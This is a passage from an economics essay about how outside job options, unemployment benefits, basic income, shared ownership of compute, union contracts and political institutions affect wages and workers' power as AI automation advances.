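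Outside offers are hard to study because whatever makes workers attractive to other firms usually makes them more valuable to their current employer too. Caldwell and Harmon (2019), in *Outside Options, Bargaining, and Wages*, got around this by studying news of job openings, which people often hear from former coworkers. Using monthly records of everyone employed at Danish companies from 2008 to 2016, they counted new positions at the firms where each person's former coworkers now worked. Two people doing the same job at the same firm can have different former coworkers, so one may hear of openings that the other doesn't.

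Ten more new positions raised a person's chance of changing jobs that month by 15 percent, from a base of about 1 percent, and raised earnings over the year by about $50. Most people got nothing, but if the whole gain went to people who used the news to renegotiate, their base pay rose by about 11 percent. Openings at the firms of future coworkers, whom the person had not yet met, had no comparable effect, so general demand for the person's skills is an unlikely explanation.

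People who stayed at their firm gained about a fifth as much as people who moved. They would have gained nothing if firms set pay in advance and never renegotiated, and they would have gained as much as the movers if every firm paid the going rate for a skill. Professionals gained nearly five times as much as the least skilled workers, and women gained less than men at each skill level. Caldwell and Harmon estimate that less skilled workers benefit from outside jobs mostly by taking them, while more skilled workers can often use an offer to get a raise from their current employer.

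*Outside Options in the Labor Market* (Caldwell and Danieli, 2021) estimates how many job options a worker has from the range of jobs and places in which similar workers are employed. It compares Germans who worked in the same industry but lived in regions where other industries were growing at different rates. Access to 10 percent more options raised wages by about 1.9 percent. Differences in options, mainly due to how far people could commute or move, explained about a quarter of the German pay gap between men and women.

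The economists Gregor Schubert, Anna Stansbury and Bledi Taska report in a research brief for the Cato Institute that having few employers to choose from lowers pay. They used online job postings from 2011 to 2019 to measure how far a few employers dominated hiring in more than 100,000 local labor markets, and 16 million résumés to track moves between occupations. Going from a typical market to one of the most concentrated 5 percent lowered pay by 6.5 percent on average. The drop was 10.7 percent for occupations that people rarely leave for comparable work, such as nursing, and a little over 3 percent for bank tellers and counter attendants, who move easily into other occupations.

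They also estimated that a 1 percent rise in pay in the other occupations a worker could enter raises the worker's own pay by about 0.1 percent, much less than the full match in Baumol's model. But the estimate relies on differences between cities, so it would miss the effect of a raise that reaches an occupation everywhere at once, and it probably understates the long-run link.

### Benefits barely raise pay

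In *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues (2020) tested unemployment as an outside option, using four reforms of unemployment benefits in Austria in 1976, 1985, 1989 and 2001. Each reform raised benefits for people at some salary levels but not others, by as much as 28 percent in 1985. Austria suits the test because workers who quit can claim benefits after a 28-day wait, so someone who threatens to leave would have the benefit to live on.

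To work out what the formula predicts, they described the outside option as a mixture. A worker who leaves spends a fraction τ of the following years on benefits b and the rest in a new job at wage w′:

outside option = τ × b + (1 − τ) × w′

An extra dollar of benefits raises this directly by τ. The worker would bargain in the next job too, so w′ also rises, which improves the outside option again. Adding up all the rounds gives

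rise in wage per extra dollar of benefits = (1 − s)τ / (1 − (1 − s)(1 − τ))

Studies of firms that become more productive suggest that workers receive about 10 cents of each extra dollar, so s is about 0.1. In Austrian records, τ is about 0.104. With these values, the formula predicts that an extra dollar of benefits raises wages by 48 cents. Some people without jobs receive no benefits, and accounting for this lowers the prediction to 24 cents.

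Wages rose by less than 1 cent per dollar of extra unemployment benefits, and the main analysis rules out a rise of more than 3 cents. Jäger and colleagues found the same for low-paid workers and for people hired out of unemployment, whose pay was not fixed by an earlier contract. The response was still this small after two years. Unions in Austria negotiate minimum pay by industry, but manufacturing firms pay over 20 percent more than the minimum on average, so employers had room to adjust wages. To fit even a 3-cent response, the bargaining formula would need a workers' bargaining share of about 0.77, nearly eight times what the studies of productive firms imply.

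One explanation is that a worker's real alternative is another job, as the Danish and German evidence suggests. Another is that each side's main threat is to prolong the negotiation rather than end it, so an outside option matters only if it is better than the deal being offered. This theory would change the table above. A $40 machine would leave a $32.50 wage unchanged, because the shop would gain nothing by switching, and a $20 machine would cut the wage to $20 instead of $17.50. The wage still could not exceed the cost of the machine.

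### What a basic income would do to wages

If other jobs raise pay and benefits barely do, a basic income could support people who have lost their bargaining power without restoring much of it. The formula also supports this conclusion, because people lose unemployment benefits when they take a job but keep a basic income. A barber with a basic income of $10 an hour gets that $10 whether or not they work, so the gap between working and not working stays the same. A basic income can raise the barber's wage only indirectly, for example if having more money makes them value free time more or means they can afford to hold out longer.

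Trials in the United States show some of that indirect effect. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) gave 1,000 people with low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 people who got $50 a month. According to the abstract, as quoted in The Editors' *How “Effective” Is Guaranteed Income?*, the larger payment lowered recipients' other income by about $1,500 a year, an eighth of the transfer. They worked 1.3 to 1.4 fewer hours a week, and the share in the labor force fell by 2 percentage points. But Vivalt and colleagues found no effect on the quality of people's jobs. If the money had greatly strengthened recipients' bargaining position, some of them should have ended up in better jobs.

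Other trials found only partly similar results. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, reviewed at least 122 American pilots. On average, the payments raised the share of people with jobs by 0.8 percentage points across the 30 randomized trials with published employment results, but lowered it by 3.2 points in the four largest. Corinth and Mayhew put more trust in the large trials but caution against applying any of the trials' results to a permanent national program.

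The Austrian result might not carry over to such a program either. Austrian workers expected to spend only a tenth of their time on benefits after leaving a job, because most would soon find another. If there were no other jobs, this share, τ, would be close to 1, and the formula would predict that wages would rise by 90 cents per dollar of a benefit that stopped on hiring. Jäger and colleagues compared groups with different prospects and found no response in any of them, but τ reached only about 0.2 even in the group most exposed to unemployment.

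The study also could not detect the way a universal income would be most likely to raise wages. It compared workers whose benefits rose with unaffected workers in the same labor market, so it would have missed anything that changed everyone's wages. A permanent income large enough to live on could lead many people to stop working, and employers would then have to pay more to attract the rest.

The cost of the machine also limits how far a basic income can raise wages. Suppose a basic income makes barbers unwilling to work for less than $18 an hour. If the machine costs $20 an hour to rent, pay settles between $18 and $20. If barbers hold out for $25, the shop rents the machine instead. They still have the basic income, but their protection then depends almost entirely on its size rather than on wages.

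### Shares in the machines

Restrepo suggests spreading the income from compute through a universal income, or by treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing what it earns. In his model, payments from either would grow much faster than wages. In the earlier example, 100 maintenance workers each earn $30 an hour and a unit of compute earns $3. If the workers together owned a tenth of the compute, each would receive $3 an hour from it when there were 1,000 units in total, $30 (the same as their wage) when there were 10,000, and $3,000 when there were a million.

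Like a basic income, income from a share of the machines continues when the owner takes a job, so it does little to raise the wage. Because a share is property, it is harder to take away than a basic income, which depends on each year's budget. A government can still tax or seize the share. A single public fund is somewhere in between, because people benefit from it without owning anything they could sell.

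The best-known fund of this kind is Norway's, which invests the country's oil revenue. It holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, according to the essay series *The Intelligence Curse* by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine. A 3 percent return would pay every Norwegian about $9,000 a year, which is useful but hardly enough to live on in Norway.

### Contracts and licenses that keep machines out

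Some workers have won contracts that limit how employers use machines. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024, partly over automation, and their 2025 contract bars fully automated equipment. Screen actors struck for almost four months in 2023 and won a rule that studios generally need a performer's consent, and must pay, to use a digital replica. The screenwriters' contract lets writers use AI as a tool but forbids studios from using it to undermine writers' credit, according to Bivens and Zipperer (2024), in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*.

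In the barber's case, a ban on the $20 machine would raise the wage from $17.50 back to $32.50 if customers still paid $50. They won't if a shop across the street uses the machine and charges $20. The barber's work is then worth only $20 to the barber's own shop, so the wage stays at $17.50 despite the ban. A ban therefore protects pay only if it covers most of the competition. The dockworkers' contract covers ports along two coasts, which shippers can't easily avoid. The actors' contract binds the studios that signed it, but not a company elsewhere that makes films with synthetic performers.

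Licensing laws reach further because they apply to every shop in a state. A license now protects barbers only from unlicensed people, so protection from machines would depend on whether legislators required a licensed person to be present. Customers would pay higher prices under such a rule, and they could vote against legislators who supported it.

The cheaper the machine, the more an employer would pay to escape the ban. Under the ban, the shop earns $17.50 from each hour of the barber's work. With a $20 machine and no ban it would earn $30, so it would pay up to $12.50 an hour to end the ban. The barber would refuse that offer, because leaving for an outside option worth $15 would mean losing $17.50 an hour. With a $5 machine, the shop would pay up to $27.50, and both sides would gain from a buyout. West Coast dockworkers made a similar trade in 1960, when they accepted new machinery in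 exchange for guaranteed pay and money for early retirement. So a contract can be worth money to workers even after their work has lost its value, if they can still enforce the contract.

### Whether institutions matter more than technology

The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington research group that favors stronger unions, argues that the balance of power between workers and employers matters much more for pay than technology does. Writing for the institute, Bivens and Zipperer say that most workers' pay has lagged behind productivity since 1979 because unions shrank, the minimum wage lost value and policymakers tolerated high unemployment. According to an op-ed in DC Journal, productivity rose 122 percent from 1948 to 1979 and the typical worker's hourly compensation rose 95 percent. From 1979 to 2025, productivity rose 86 percent and typical hourly pay only 32 percent.

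Bivens and Zipperer's best evidence is the late 1990s, when unemployment fell very low and wages grew strongly. The internet was spreading and productivity growth sped up in those years, so pay should have suffered if rapid technical change were the problem. They also point to the electronic recorders in long-haul trucks. Regulators wanted the recorders so they could check that drivers rested, but companies now use them to avoid paying for time when the truck isn't moving. The recorders could also prove how long a driver had waited unpaid at a port. Bivens and Zipperer think a strong truckers' union in the 1950s would have refused to let companies use them to withhold pay.

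This is good evidence that fast technical progress doesn't by itself lower pay. But employers still needed truckers and the office workers of the 1990s. Most of the institutions Bivens and Zipperer want to rebuild would work by raising either the worker's bargaining share or the outside option. In the table, raising the share from 0.2 to 0.8 adds $15 to the wage when the machine costs $40, but only $3 when it costs $20, and nothing when it costs $15. Low unemployment would also help less if machines could fill the jobs it created at the same cost. A minimum wage above the cost of the machine would lead the shop to rent one.

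Bivens and Zipperer concede that AI could be the exception, though they saw no evidence of it in 2024. The Economic Policy Institute (2026) repeated its position at a May 2026 event. How long that position remains right depends mostly on how far the cost of replacing a worker stays above the worker's outside option.

### Power that rests on being needed

Strikes and political influence also depend partly on people's work being needed. Borretti, in *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us*, points out that even the most powerful people need others to drive the trucks and staff the police, and those others can refuse. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped today, but that under full substitution "we would not be missed."

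In his model, if all 100 maintenance workers went on strike, output would drop from $6,000 an hour to $3,000 with 1,000 units of compute. It would drop by 9 percent with 10,000 units and by 0.1 percent with a million. The strikers would lose their wages, but nobody else, including their employers, would lose money, because each worker earns exactly what they add to output.

Taxes on pay would also matter less. A 30 percent tax on these workers' wages would raise $900 an hour regardless of the amount of compute, which is 15 percent of output with 1,000 units and 0.03 percent with a million. The government could tax the income from compute instead, and a 1 percent tax on the income from a million units would raise $30,000 an hour, ten times the workers' total pay. But its revenue would no longer depend on whether most citizens had good jobs.

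In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine argue that states build schools, courts and roads largely because productive citizens pay taxes and can threaten a government's hold on power. They compare a fully automated economy with countries that live on oil or minerals. Such countries can neglect their people and still fund the state, and many do. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country. Drago and Laine propose watching whether the revenue mix shifts toward that of Norway or Saudi Arabia, where oil supplies about 30 and 75 percent of revenue respectively.

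Some oil states treat their people much better than others, though. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, about $8,000 a year from 1995 to 2014, and each had had one ruler since the 1970s. In a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, which Drago and Laine quote, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths were still 109 per thousand in 2010. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers who fear revolt spend more on their people. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect anyone from a government with AI surveillance and autonomous drones.

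They also argue that competition between countries limits what any government can choose. A state that taxed its AI companies to fund a basic income might fall behind one that didn't. They use weapons as a historical example. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite with bronze weapons could dominate the rest. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary people, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. By this reasoning, machines that fight and produce without people would make power and wealth more concentrated.

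The argument is strongest for dictatorships. In rich democracies, retired people do little paid work but receive large pensions, partly because so many of them vote. Displaced workers are not in quite the same position, since retired people paid taxes while they worked and younger voters expect to grow old themselves. Still, pensions show that voters can keep a large claim on output after they stop producing. Drago and Laine partly agree, since they think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse.

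Voters could still lose power if wealth buys political influence. Thompson and colleagues warn that the shareholders of AI companies might gain overwhelming political power, and that pay might then no longer match what workers add to output. Even the modest wage in Restrepo's model depends on competitive markets, which a few dominant owners would have little reason to preserve.

Much may therefore depend on what people secure while employers and governments still need them. IPPR's *Strike while AI is hot* proposes portable benefits that workers could spend on union membership, legal help or training, so that worker organizations are strong before AI spreads further. People who stand to lose from the change may also slow it. AEI's *The End of Work* quotes the economist Ben Jones, who expects owners of existing capital and workers with existing skills to try to block advances that would make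 that capital or those skills worthless.

Norway is the encouraging precedent, but its circumstances were unusual. It had been a stable democracy for decades, with a capable civil service and little corruption, before it had any oil money. Drago and Laine cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.
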